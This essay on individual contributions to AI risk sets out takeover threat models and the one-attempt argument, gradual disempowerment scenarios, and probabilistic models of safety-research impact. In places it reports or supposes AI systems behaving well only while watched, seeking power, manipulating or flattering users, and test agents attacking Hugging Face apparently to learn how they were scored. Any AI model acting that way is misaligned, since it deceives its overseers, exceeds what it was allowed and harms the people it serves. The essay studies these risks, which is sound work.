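*Maximal cluelessness* (Mogensen 2019) applies maximality to complex cases. If a donation's indirect effects matter far more than its direct ones, and reasonable probability functions differ on whether those indirect effects are good or bad, maximality permits a donor to choose a charity that does far less visible good, such as one that grants the wishes of sick children over one that prevents malaria. Mogensen doesn't present this as a welcome result. He concludes that no compelling decision theory can take the long-term future seriously and acknowledge how uncertain we are about it while still supporting the usual priorities of effective altruists, who try to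 do as much good as they can with their resources.

When applied to collective harm, the argument is a more serious problem for Kagan's reply than any doubt about thresholds. A shopper may be able to show that a purchase adds about one chicken to production. But if she also has to count the meat industry's effects over the next thousand years, the expected effects may range from very bad to very good, and buying the chicken would be permissible.

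Chappell answers that effects we can't foresee give us no reason to favor either choice, so we should act on the reasons we can see. On his view, saving a child has an expected value of one life saved until someone shows that another estimate is better. He adds that a life matters no less because the unknown effects are larger, since what counts is "the size of the drop, not the size of the ocean". This is persuasive where we know nothing about the distant effects. It is less persuasive in complex cases, because we can partly foresee the population effects of saving lives, as we can the developer's lawsuit, and Chappell doesn't fully explain why we should still rely on the direct effect when we are unsure about the rest.

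His stronger objection to wide sets of probabilities is that they may imply we have as much reason to support an imaginary "For Malaria Foundation" as the real charity that fights the disease. Most people are surer that this is wrong than of any theory of imprecise credences, so they could reasonably conclude that the set was too wide. That gives them a reason to look for a narrower set, but not a way to choose which probability functions to drop.

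Giving up imprecise credences may not solve the problem. In *Simplifying cluelessness*, Trammell (2019) sketches an account that doesn't depend on them and still holds that orthodox decision theory can't handle cluelessness.

Anthony DiGiovanni argued in a series of essays in 2025 that the uncertainty is deeper than a set of probability functions over known outcomes suggests. People who try to improve the far future have thought of many possible consequences only vaguely or not at all. Mira knows that the developer may sue, but she can't give even imprecise probabilities to any dangers that have never occurred to her, and she has no good reason to assume that they balance out. DiGiovanni concludes that impartial altruists may have no grounds for preferring one strategy to another when they count all the consequences.

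*Defusing cluelessness with degrees of justification*, a forum post, tries to get more guidance out of the set than maximality does, on the idea that some functions in the set may be better justified than others. A commenter on the post agrees that a good rule would have to use such information but doubts that any exists. The proposal also has to avoid reverting to the view it was meant to improve on. If the degrees of justification are numbers that Mira can multiply her three estimates by, she is back to a single expected value, and a weight of 1 percent on the low target is enough to make her sign. If they only rank the functions, she still has to decide how much a poorly supported function should count when it is the only one that favors catching the bus.

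## Sudden AI takeover: an all-or-nothing catastrophe

Mira can start another petition if this one fails, and a party that loses an election can stand again in a few years. Some people who work on AI expect no second chance. They fear that an AI far more capable than any human will either take over the world or not, and that nobody could undo a takeover. Even if the catastrophe would be as sudden and final as they think, it doesn't follow that one person's work on AI safety either decides the outcome or does nothing.

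### What makes a catastrophe existential

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would either "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life" or permanently and drastically limit its potential. A world war fought with conventional weapons, however horrible, doesn't qualify because humanity could eventually recover.

In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It could be extinction, an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation, or a permanent dystopia. Extinction is harder to define than it seems. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, Greaves points out that it wouldn't be an existential catastrophe if Earth became uninhabitable but people or their successors lived just as well on other planets.

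Both definitions require the loss to be permanent, but neither requires it to be sudden. Ord adds suddenness separately, by taking a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event". Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls this the conventional picture of AI catastrophe and contrasts it with one in which smaller harms accumulate until society collapses.

### The one-attempt argument

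Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, hold an especially stark version of the conventional picture. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that everyone will die if anyone uses anything like current methods to build a superintelligence, an AI smarter than humanity as a whole. A central reason is that no one would survive the first serious failure to try again. Yudkowsky had already written in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that "failing on the first really dangerous try is fatal".

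The book's online supplement sets out the argument in *A Closer Look at Before and After*. It has roughly four premises:

1. Somebody will build an AI, or a group of AIs, that could kill everyone or prevent people from correcting it.
2. Until then, people can safely test only weaker systems, which have no realistic chance of taking over.
3. A system that behaves well without that chance may behave badly once it has it.
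4. If it does, nobody will be left to learn from the mistake.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to choosing a dictator. You could first make your co-worker Bob the mock dictator of your town to see whether he abuses his power. Good behaviour there would tell you little about what he would do with an army, because the townspeople are watching him and can still throw him out.

Researchers could instead trick a weaker AI into believing it has a chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that this tests only an AI that people can fool and that has no real weapons. They also reject having several superintelligences police one another, partly because that scheme too would have to work the first time.

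In *Irretrievability* (2026), Yudkowsky defends the argument with examples from engineering. NASA had experience from earlier space probes, excellent physics and years to prepare, but it lost the Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit. The most likely explanation is that fuel vapours leaked during the eleven-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. No test on Earth had reproduced those months in space. Engineers designed the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio so that they could fix problems after launch. In 1982, an update meant to protect the lander's battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, and the lander could no longer receive corrections.

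### How much do earlier tests teach?

A failure can be irreversible and still be unlikely. Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, observes that someone who drinks a poisoned bottle of water can't learn from the mistake, but hardly anyone worries about bottled water. People also sometimes succeed at difficult things the first time, as they did with the moon landing after practising under similar enough but less dangerous conditions. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports pessimism only if people can't learn enough about stronger AIs by testing weaker ones.

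The AI researcher Paul Christiano accused Yudkowsky of blurring two claims: that people must succeed on the first critical try, and that they can't learn anything from experiments beforehand. Yudkowsky denies making the second claim. He says NASA did learn from its earlier probes, but not enough. A commenter on his post replies that the real disagreement is about how much carries over from weak systems to strong ones, and that the post doesn't settle this. That seems right. Yudkowsky's examples include Viking 1, which had worked on Mars for six years before the faulty update. They show that careful preparation can fail, but not how often it does, because he picked them for having failed.

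Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, doubts that there will be a clean break between AIs weak enough to study safely and AIs strong enough to kill everyone. If capabilities grow gradually, methods that work on one generation may work on the next. A failed takeover attempt may also serve as a warning. The forum post *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* grants that an AI with only a 10 percent chance of success might make such an attempt because it expects stronger rivals later. But an AI that could be 95 percent confident of success would still be in a new situation. Even with gradual growth, there is a point after which failure is final, although the last safe test would be closer to the conditions that follow it.

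Kraus gives other reasons for doubt. Better security, constant monitoring, or the billions of capable AI agents that could exist by then might stop a takeover. Weaker AIs might help researchers align stronger ones, and governments might react to earlier disruptions.

Whether other AIs would help depends on how a takeover could happen. Carlsmith distinguishes between a single AI that could take over alone, a group that could take over by coordinating, and AIs that could disempower humanity by seeking power separately, over a short or long period. He thinks it is plausible that no single AI will ever be able to take over alone, and he thinks people should work to keep it that way. Preventing a coordinated takeover is harder, because people may need powerful AIs to restrain one another, and those AIs might cooperate instead. If AIs sought power separately over a long period, people would have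 more time to notice and correct each attempt.

Another commenter on Yudkowsky's post asks whether an AI's first takeover attempt might also be its only one. Someone else remarks that in war both sides may have only one attempt, and one of them still wins, so having one attempt doesn't by itself make humanity likely to lose. But the two sides may not be in the same position, because defeating one AI wouldn't necessarily stop a later one from trying.

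*Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review in *Reason*, objects that Yudkowsky and Soares build their conclusion into their definition of intelligence. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) object that the pair's case can't be tested. Nobody could run the decisive experiment and survive a bad result, but people can check whether a safety method that worked on one generation of AI still works on the next, which gives some evidence about how well such methods carry over.

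### The wheel and the envelope

A failure becomes final once AI systems cross a threshold of capability. The amount of work people must do to prevent the failure is a separate matter, and it may have no threshold.

Suppose people can complete up to 100 equally useful safety projects before a company switches on a superintelligence. Whether it takes over might depend on one spin of a truly random wheel with 100 equal slots, all red at first. Each project paints one slot white, and the AI takes over if the wheel stops on red. After 60 projects, 40 slots are still red, so the risk is 40 percent. The 61st project lowers it to 39 percent. The AI either takes over or doesn't, but no particular project is the one that makes the world safe.

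Alternatively, safety might require a fixed but unknown number of projects, with every number from 1 to 100 equally likely. The AI takes over if people complete fewer projects than that. After 60 projects, the risk is again 40 percent, because 40 of the possible numbers are higher than 60. The 61st project lowers it to 39 percent, because the required number might be exactly 61.

If a takeover would kill 8 billion people, the 61st project saves 80 million lives in expectation either way.

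| | Wheel | Envelope |
|---|---|---|
| Risk after 60 projects | 40% | 40% |
| Risk after 61 projects | 39% | 39% |
| What the 61st project does | certainly lowers the chance of a takeover by one point | has a 1 in 100 chance of preventing a takeover, and otherwise does nothing |
| Expected lives saved | 80 million | 80 million |

The envelope works like the town's sandbags. The risk is the probability that people haven't yet done enough. As they do more, it falls at a rate equal to the probability density of the threshold at their current level of effort.

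The risk curve alone doesn't determine whether the wheel or the envelope is the better picture, because any curve that never rises as effort increases fits both. For example, a risk that never fell below 10 percent whatever people did could be pictured as a wheel with some slots that nobody could paint, or as an envelope with a 10 percent chance of holding a number that nobody could reach.

Yudkowsky's defenders tend to talk as if there were an envelope, since they ask whether people will learn enough before the first critical try. If the requirement is far beyond anything people are likely to do, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the risk curve is nearly flat at present levels of effort. One more project then has little expected effect because the threshold is far away, not because the outcome is all-or-nothing. The same is true of a purchase from Richard when his sales are nowhere near the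 level at which he prints more shirts.

### Who should care which picture is right?

Someone who wants to save as many lives as possible in expectation can treat the wheel and the envelope alike, unless she can find out the number in the envelope. If she learns that it is 80, the 61st project is useless unless 19 more follow it, so she might do better to organise twenty projects than to pay for one. She could not learn anything similar about a truly random wheel through research.

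The difference may also matter to people who ignore very small probabilities. Suppose there are a million tiny projects instead of 100, and Ana ignores any probability below 1 in 100,000. With an envelope, her project has a 1 in a million chance of completing the required number, so she ignores it. With a wheel of a million slots, her project certainly lowers the chance of a takeover, which may be 40 percent, far above her cutoff.

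Every slot on the wheel is equally unlikely. If Ana replies that she can ignore the slot she painted because the wheel probably won't stop there, she will have to ignore every red slot for the same reason and conclude that there is no danger. Her treatment of the envelope has the same problem. Each possible number has a probability of 1 in a million, but she can't ignore them all, because one of them is on the card. Anyone who ignores small probabilities needs a principled way to group possibilities before applying the cutoff.

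Other people want to have made a difference themselves. Suppose that people complete 61 projects and the AI doesn't take over. In the envelope example, the number on the card is now equally likely to be anything from 1 to 61. Each project was decisive if the number is 61 and made no difference if it is lower. So someone who paid for one project has a 1 in 61 chance of having made the difference between survival and catastrophe, and will probably never know whether they did.

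With the wheel, she can be certain that she made a takeover less likely. But if the spin is truly random, there may be no fact about where the wheel would have stopped without her project, and so no fact about whether she prevented a takeover. She should therefore hope for the wheel if she wants to have lowered the risk, but she might prefer the envelope if she wants to have averted the catastrophe herself. The people whose lives are at stake have no reason to prefer either one.

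### Surviving several catastrophes

Carlsmith notes that even if the first AI capable of taking over is safe, somebody may build a more powerful one. If 20 such systems each carried an independent 5 percent risk of takeover, the chance of surviving all of them would be 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. If the risk never fell, a takeover would become almost certain as people built more systems. If the risk started at 5 percent and halved with each new system, humanity would have about a 90 percent chance of surviving no matter how many systems people built.

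Survival probabilities also multiply when the dangers are of different kinds. If the chance of surviving AI is 60 percent and the chance of surviving pandemics is 50 percent, and the two are independent, the chance of surviving both is 30 percent. Work that raises the chance of surviving AI by one percentage point then raises the overall chance by 0.5 percentage points. If other people's work raises the chance of surviving pandemics to 90 percent, the same work on AI adds 0.9 points. The value of one person's contribution to AI safety therefore depends on what others do about pandemics, even if work on one problem doesn't change the risk from the other.

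The multiplication can also make the project with the smaller percentage-point gain the better one. Elga, Zhu and Griffiths (2025), in *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks*, give the example of two catastrophes that humanity has a 4 percent and a 40 percent chance of surviving. Raising the 4 percent to 9 percent increases the overall chance of survival from 1.6 percent to 3.6 percent (9 percent of 40 percent), whereas raising the 40 percent to 80 percent increases it to only 3.2 percent (4 percent of 80 percent).

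Elga and colleagues work out how to divide a budget among such risks. Let s be the current chance of surviving a risk and a the amount by which each dollar raises it. The ratio s/a, which they call the risk's complacency, is the number of dollars that would double the chance of survival. The best plan is to spend first on the risk with the lowest ratio. Spending raises that ratio, and once it reaches the next lowest, the money should go to both risks so that their ratios rise together.

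For example, suppose a fund has $100 million to spend on two risks. Humanity has a 20 percent chance of surviving the first, and spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance by 20 percentage points. Humanity has a 45 percent chance of surviving the second, and spending the whole budget on it would raise that chance by 30 points. The ratios start at $100 million and $150 million. The best plan is to spend $75 million on the first risk and $25 million on the second, which brings both ratios to $175 million.

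| Spending on the two risks | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|
| Nothing on either | 9% |
| $100 million on the second | 15% |
| $50 million on each | 18% |
| $100 million on the first | 18% |
| $75 million on the first, $25 million on the second | 18.4% |

A fund that only tried to buy the most percentage points for its money would spend its whole budget on the second risk, which gives the worst result of the four options.

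Elga and colleagues tested how well people solve such problems. They asked Americans recruited online to imagine running an organisation that reduces existential risk and to divide $100 million among three projects. Participants knew the probability of each disaster and how far spending would reduce it, and their goal was to minimise the probability that any of the three disasters occurred. Each participant solved six problems from a set of 120.

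The 783 people who finished the first experiment and passed an attention check divided the money more evenly than they should have. They correctly gave more to risks that responded well to spending, but they gave far too little to the risks that humanity was least likely to survive. A simple model in which people weigh these two considerations separately predicted their average choices better than the optimal rule did. In that model, they gave the chance of survival a weight of 0.97, while matching the best allocations would have required about 3.6. Their weight for responsiveness was closer to the best value, at 2.4 instead of 3.0.

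The second experiment tested whether the wording caused these mistakes. One version, with 797 participants, described the probability of avoiding each disaster instead of the probability of suffering it. Another, with 492, also gave the factor by which the whole budget would multiply that probability, which should have made the comparison much easier. People made the same mistakes in both. The extra number seems to have confused participants, since 59 percent failed the attention check in that version, compared with about a third in the others. Elga and colleagues suggest showing decision-makers complete budgets, each labelled with its effect on the total risk.

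The participants were members of the public dividing imaginary money, and people who work on these risks might do better. Their mistakes may also do less harm than the gap between their budgets and the best ones suggests. In the example with two risks, an even split lowers the chance of survival by less than half a percentage point compared with the best split. Elga and colleagues also assume that each dollar spent on a risk lowers it by the same amount, which they admit is usually unrealistic, and that the risks are independent. But an aligned AI might help prevent pandemics and a hostile one might start them, so the chance of surviving both risks could be higher than the product of the chances of surviving each.

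## Gradual loss of human control over AI: harm in degrees

People could lose control of AI gradually, and AI could do great harm without taking over. An unstoppable AI takeover, by contrast, would be a single enormous step in the harm function. Kasirzadeh calls the sudden catastrophe view the decisive hypothesis. Under her accumulative hypothesis, many smaller disruptions weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

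She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. Faked videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out three continents. Financial markets crash, people who no longer trust anything they hear start rioting, and regional conflicts grow into wars. None of the earlier harms threatened humanity by itself, but together they left society unable to cope with the blackout.

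Kasirzadeh compares the gradual loss of human control over AI to the build-up of greenhouse gases. A climate tipping point is a closer comparison, because the harm in her scenario grows gradually only until it reaches a threshold and causes a collapse.

### Damage and repair

Nobody can say how much damage would be too much, partly because that depends on the size of the next shock. Suppose one shock hits society every year, it is equally likely to be any size from 0 to 100, and society collapses if the shock is larger than its resilience. With a resilience of 99, the chance of collapse is 1 percent a year. If a small AI-related harm, such as a wave of fraud, lowers resilience by 0.001, that chance rises to 1.001 percent.

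If people repair the damage within a year, the fraud adds no risk after that. If they never repair it, the fraud adds about 1 in 3,300 to the chance of a collapse within 50 years, roughly 30 times as much as if they repair it within a year. The accumulative hypothesis therefore depends as much on how fast people repair damage as on how fast AI causes it. Kasirzadeh allows for partial recoveries but expects society to become more fragile overall, because disruptions in one area worsen those in others. She doesn't estimate how fast this would happen or where the threshold lies.

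She considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity. She answers that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when an outbreak in one region became a global emergency. The pandemic shows that a disruption can spread everywhere, but it is much weaker evidence that a collapse would be permanent, because most of the world recovered.

### Institutions that no longer need people

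*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control without any AI trying to seize it. Economies, cultures and states now mostly serve human interests, partly because people steer them deliberately, for instance by voting or choosing what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. A government that depends on taxpayers, soldiers and clerks needs enough of them to cooperate. This protection is easy to overlook because no society has ever managed without human labour.

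If AI does more of the work, institutions need people less and have less reason to respond to them.

- In the economy, companies replace workers with AI, and later managers too. People lose their wages, and with them much of their influence over what the economy produces.
- In culture, AI produces more of the articles, stories and conversation that shape what people want. A culture that left its members unable to work used to die out, but it could survive if AI did the work.
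- In politics, a state that can tax AI companies and police its territory with machines no longer depends on its citizens. Officials rely on AI to draft laws and carry them out, so elections change less and less.

Each of these losses makes the others harder to resist. Companies that grow rich from AI can lobby for weaker rules, and citizens without jobs have less to bargain with. Competition also pushes companies and countries to replace slow human decision-makers, since those that keep them may fall behind those that don't. Kulveit and colleagues think the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible.

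*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, suggests that people will probably compete with teams of people and AI assistants before they compete with independent AI agents. If these teams are more efficient than people working alone, they will win even if their work no longer reflects the values of the people in them. Important work could then drift away from human values while people are still nominally doing it.

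Paul Christiano gave an earlier account of the same danger in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thinks machine learning makes it much easier to pursue goals that we can measure than goals that we can't. For example, it is easier for the police to count reported crimes than to measure how safe people are. A powerful AI told to reduce reported crime might hide failures and suppress complaints. For a while people could notice such problems and choose better measures, but eventually the systems would become too complicated for them to correct. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper" and doubts there would be a clear moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong.

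Christiano also describes "going out with a bang", in which some AI systems might seek influence and behave well for as long as that brought them more of it. Society would come to rely on them until it could no longer recover if many of them failed together. A war or a natural disaster might then set off a cascade of failures. So his account, like Kasirzadeh's, can end in a sudden catastrophe after a long, gradual decline.

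### Would people let it happen?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenarios of both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. include only feedback that makes things worse, with society sliding towards catastrophe without much opposition. Jedlička thinks this is unrealistic because people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He borrows the historian Alex Roland's metaphor that technology opens a door but people decide whether to walk through it.

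This is a good reason to doubt any forecast of steady decline, though it doesn't show that the decline would be milder. Jedlička expects conflict and warns of a "social singularity", a sudden break in society caused by the expectation of very advanced AI, much as a rumour of bankruptcy can ruin a sound bank. Resistance might restore human control or turn a gradual loss into an abrupt crisis.

The forum post *thoughts on gradual disempowerment* makes a different criticism, that a small elite would keep its influence even though most people might lose theirs. Even if nobody earned wages, some people would still own companies, land and shares. AI could invest this wealth for them, and governments could tax whatever AIs earned. The people running the leading states and AI companies could also ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and they would be few enough to agree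 on how to prevent it. The post concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are cases of power concentration or of misalignment, meaning that AIs don't pursue the goals people intend. Its guess is that everyone losing control despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either of these.

Christiano's essay offers a possible reply in its description of investors who still own shares in ever more profitable companies but whose advisers manipulate them into thinking they are having an effect. Their wealth on paper would give them little real control. But this reply assumes the advisers are misaligned, so it supports the post's claim that the danger depends on misalignment. For the billions of people outside the elite, it may not matter much whether they lose their influence to machines or to a few other people.

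The post also suggests waiting, because a gradual problem gives people time to study it and respond with AI's help. This would be sensible if people could easily recognise the problem and kept the power to act on it, but Christiano expects neither. He thinks people will be getting richer while it happens, and that countries that slow down will fall behind economically and militarily. The post does take one version seriously, in which AIs don't seek power but flatter their users and play down the long-term risks, and people adopt beliefs that justify relying on the AIs.

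### The 2026 incidents

AI has already done some harm without causing a catastrophe. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part, apparently to find out how the test scored them. Another incident that year involved access to an Australian Medicare portal.

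These incidents show that a loss of control can be partial and temporary. It is harder to tell whether they are early steps towards catastrophe or separate small harms. They would be steps in Kasirzadeh's sense if each left society less able to cope with the next. One sign would be that people took longer to recover each time, as parts of the climate may do when they approach a tipping point, but two incidents are too few to establish such a trend.

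These incidents could also be a warning without adding to any lasting damage. If agents that go beyond their instructions can attack a company today, more capable agents might do something far worse, even if people have repaired all the damage from the earlier attack. On this reading, the incidents don't contribute to a sudden takeover but are evidence of how likely one is, including one that gives people no second chance.

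Small incidents may even make a catastrophe less likely. OpenAI paused some of its training after the attack, and Christiano thinks people may not respond to the larger risk until they have had a clear warning. He also thinks that if people are good at stopping small failures, they may never see a medium-sized one. Suppose an incident does 1 unit of harm but prompts reforms that lower the chance of a 10,000-unit catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. It then prevents 10 units of expected harm. The total harm from small incidents is therefore a poor measure of how close a catastrophe is. This doesn't justify allowing attacks, since studying a failure in a safe test could teach the same lesson.

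### How much control people have left

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) scores human influence from 0 (people have no meaningful say) to 1 (they have strong and effective influence). Permanent disempowerment requires both a low score and no realistic way for people to regain their influence. People can therefore lose influence by degrees, but they cross a threshold when they can no longer recover it. A country whose citizens score 0.2 for ten years and then recover is in a very different position from one that stays at 0.2 forever.

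Kulveit and colleagues also distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. In the relative case, people might be richer than they are today, and even content, but control a shrinking share of the world's resources. In the absolute case, AI-run businesses would outbid people for land and energy, so people couldn't secure even basic necessities and could die.

It isn't obvious that people could stop at the comfortable stage. One hope is that laws and property rights would still protect them after AI had overtaken them, especially if AIs also had rights and profited from trade. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) argues that such rights support trade only while the AI gains more from trading than from breaking the agreement.

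For example, suppose an AI gains 10 units a year by trading with people and could gain 6 units a year by seizing their resources, after subtracting its losses from the conflict. If the value of human work to the AI falls by 1 unit a year, people are still safe after three years, when trade brings it 7 units. After five years trade brings only 5, so the AI does better by seizing their resources, and people suddenly lose everything it seizes even though their bargaining power declined gradually.

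This assumes that the AI wants ever more resources and doesn't care enough about people to leave them alone. A law that nobody could break would protect people even if they had no bargaining power, but somebody would have to enforce it. If an AI also enforces it, people are safe only if that AI wants to protect them.

### How good a surviving future would be

Even if humanity survives, its future could be anything from slightly worthwhile to wonderful. The philosopher William MacAskill treats the expected value of the future as the chance that we survive multiplied by the value of the future if we do. He calls the second factor "flourishing" and measures it as a percentage of the value of the best feasible future. "Surviving" means avoiding extinction, permanent disempowerment and other near-term catastrophes that would leave the future with roughly no value.

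In *Introducing Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) supposes that humanity has an 80 percent chance of surviving and that, if it does, the future would be 10 percent as good as it could be. Making survival certain would add 20 percent of 10 percent, or 2 percent of the best feasible value. Making the future as good as possible if humanity survives would add 80 percent of the remaining 90 percent, or 72 percent, which is 36 times as much.

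The 36-to-1 ratio compares completely solving one problem with completely solving the other. A single contributor can only slightly change one of the two factors, so she needs to know the marginal effect. With MacAskill's numbers, one more percentage point of survival adds 0.1 percent of the best feasible value, while one more percentage point of flourishing adds 0.8 percent. The advantage of flourishing at the margin is therefore 8 to 1. The table gives both ratios for the three sets of numbers he uses.

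| Chance of surviving | Value if we survive | Advantage of solving flourishing completely | Advantage of one percentage point of flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times | 8 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times | 19 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times | 99 times |

On the numbers in the top row, raising survival by a hundredth of a percentage point would do more good than working on flourishing, unless the same effort could raise flourishing by at least an eighth of that amount. MacAskill thinks flourishing is more neglected but probably harder to improve, so he claims only that the two are of roughly similar priority.

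Some people suspect that a single contributor has a better chance of slightly improving the values that guide the future than of determining whether humanity survives. Values can change by small amounts, whereas humanity either survives or doesn't. If those values last for millions of years, even a small improvement could be enormously valuable.

But even when an outcome varies by degree, individual contributions don't always change it gradually. Suppose the builders of a powerful AI are writing it a permanent constitution that gives animal welfare a weight from 0 to 100. If they average the recommendations of 1,000 advisers, an adviser who recommends 60 instead of 50 raises the weight by 0.01. If they instead choose between two finished drafts by majority vote, her vote will probably change nothing. Slightly better values may also do little to improve the future. MacAskill thinks the best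 futures are a narrow target, and if most of the value lies close to that target, moving slightly nearer from far away may hardly help.

The change also has to last. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), a later essay in MacAskill's series, argues that advanced AI could make institutions last far longer than they do now. This is a reply to the common objection that, except for extinction, the effects of what we do now will fade over long periods. A government could train an AI to enforce a constitution and give it control of the police and the army. It could store copies of the AI and periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted from their purpose. Rulers who never died could also enforce their values indefinitely.

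Such an effect gives someone a reason to act only if it is also predictable. She has to know which values would make the future better, not just that today's choices might last. That can be very hard to know, as the debate about cluelessness shows, and a lasting mistake would be worse than a temporary one.

Even the harm from human extinction may come in degrees, because another civilisation could replace ours. Forethought puts the chance that another species would eventually rebuild civilisation at more than 50 percent, as long as most other mammals survived. If no species did, it puts the chance that aliens would settle our part of the universe at around 50 percent. If these civilisations were as good as ours, preventing human extinction would be worth about 75 percent less than if the universe around us would otherwise stay empty. An AI takeover would probably leave a civilisation of AIs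 behind, so people who think a takeover would be bad in the long run are also judging how good different futures would be.

### What graded harm changes for one contributor

Suppose AI will do 1,000 units of harm, and 1,000 equally useful contributions would prevent all of it. The table compares four ways the harm might decrease as people contribute. In the top two rows, the contributor has no idea how close the next step is.

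| How the harm falls | Chance that one contribution matters | Harm it then prevents | Expected harm prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 1,000 units | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 |
| A step of 10 units at every 10th contribution | 1 in 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 1 unit with every contribution | certain | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 units with every contribution, plus one step of 900 units far out of reach | certain | 0.1 | 0.1 |

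Graded harm gives a contributor more chances to make a difference, but less harm is at stake in each. In the top three rows these two effects cancel exactly, so whether harm is graded or threshold-shaped matters mainly to people who, like Ana, ignore very small probabilities.

Steady harm also makes it safer to assume that a contribution does its equal share, because some small step is always close. Richard's customer, by contrast, was a long way from the only threshold. Someone who helps a company prevent fraud or keeps a human official in charge of a decision can expect to do some good without knowing where the final threshold lies.

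The bottom row is closer to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis. The contributor in that row is certain to prevent a little harm, but only a tenth of her equal share, because most of the harm comes in the final collapse. If the small harms also weaken society's resilience, preventing one of them also makes the collapse less likely, and her expected effect may be much larger than 0.1. How much larger depends on how long the damage would have lasted and how close society is to the point where a shock could make it collapse.

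## Safety research of unknown difficulty: what one more researcher adds

Unlike an election forecaster, someone deciding whether to work on AI safety has to estimate how likely her work is to make the difference without knowing where the threshold is. Nobody can say, even to within a factor of ten, how much research it would take to make a superintelligence safe.

In 2014, the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt suggested a way to make such estimates in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty*. His examples include building an economical fusion reactor and settling the Goldbach conjecture, an old puzzle about prime numbers. He assumes that each problem has a fixed difficulty D, and that people solve it completely once they have spent D resources on it and not at all before that. D is like the number in the envelope, except that nobody knows even roughly how large it is.

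### Every tenfold increase equally likely

Cotton-Barratt proposes a log-uniform distribution for D, which gives equal probability to ranges whose endpoints have the same ratio. D is then as likely to lie between 10,000 and 100,000 researcher-years as between 100,000 and 1 million. He offers this as a crude approximation for problems where, before work began, no tenfold range seemed to have more than about a 30 percent chance of containing D.

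Suppose people have spent x researcher-years without success, and M is the most the problem could take. The probability that they succeed by the time they have spent z is

ln(z/x) / ln(M/x)

where ln is the natural logarithm. This rises from 0 at z = x to 1 at z = M. Its slope at x is the threshold density there, so

chance that one more researcher-year solves the problem ≈ 1 / (x ln(M/x))

For example, if x is 5,000 and M is 10 million, then ln(M/x) is about 7.6, and one more researcher-year has a chance of about 1 in 38,000. If every number of researcher-years between 5,000 and 10 million were equally likely instead, the chance would be about 1 in 10 million.

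The log-uniform distribution is more plausible for someone who has no idea of the problem's scale, though the uniform distribution may look more neutral. The uniform distribution implies 99.5 percent confidence that the problem will take more than 50,000 researcher-years, ten times the effort so far, while the log-uniform implies about 70 percent. The log-uniform estimate also depends much less on M, the hardest number to guess. If M is 1 billion, the chance falls only to 1 in 61,000, compared with 1 in a billion on the uniform distribution.

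Someone who can't name a maximum could use a Pareto distribution, on which the chance is α/x. Here α reflects how quickly greater difficulties become less likely, and Cotton-Barratt would estimate it from a wide range of problems that people have solved. If α is 1, the next year has a 1 in 5,000 chance, and doubling the total effort has an even chance of being enough. But this assumes that the problem has a solution and that people might find it at any moment. Someone who sees a 50 percent chance that alignment has no solution should halve these estimates.

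All these formulas also assume that people would recognise success. A proof of the Goldbach conjecture would be easy to recognise, but people might already have done enough safety research without knowing it, so the lack of a visible solution doesn't rule out the lower values of D. If D could be anything from 100 to 10 million researcher-years, there is already a 34 percent chance that 5,000 is enough, and the chance that the next researcher-year is decisive falls to about 1 in 58,000.

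### What everyone else will have done

Other people will keep doing safety research after a new researcher joins. If the work has to be finished before somebody builds a superintelligence, her chance of being decisive depends on the threshold density at the total number of researcher-years that others will have contributed by then. The table gives the chance that one extra researcher-year is decisive, assuming that the first 5,000 weren't enough. The last two columns are for a researcher who thinks there is about a two in three chance that the difficulty is within a factor of three of her best guess.

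| Total that others reach in time | Each tenfold range equally likely | Best guess 10,000 | Best guess 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 in 38,000 | 1 in 12,000 | 1 in 1.5 billion |
| 50,000 | 1 in 380,000 | 1 in 300,000 | 1 in 5.7 million |
| 1 million | 1 in 7.6 million | 1 in 13 billion | 1 in 2.8 million |

If the best guess is that AI safety requires 1 million researcher-years of work, and others will do only 5,000, one more researcher is far below the only threshold, like the customer of the T-shirt business in Richard's paper. If others will do a million years of work instead, her year is more than 500 times as likely to be decisive. But if the best guess is that only 10,000 years are required, that million years of work almost certainly makes hers unnecessary.

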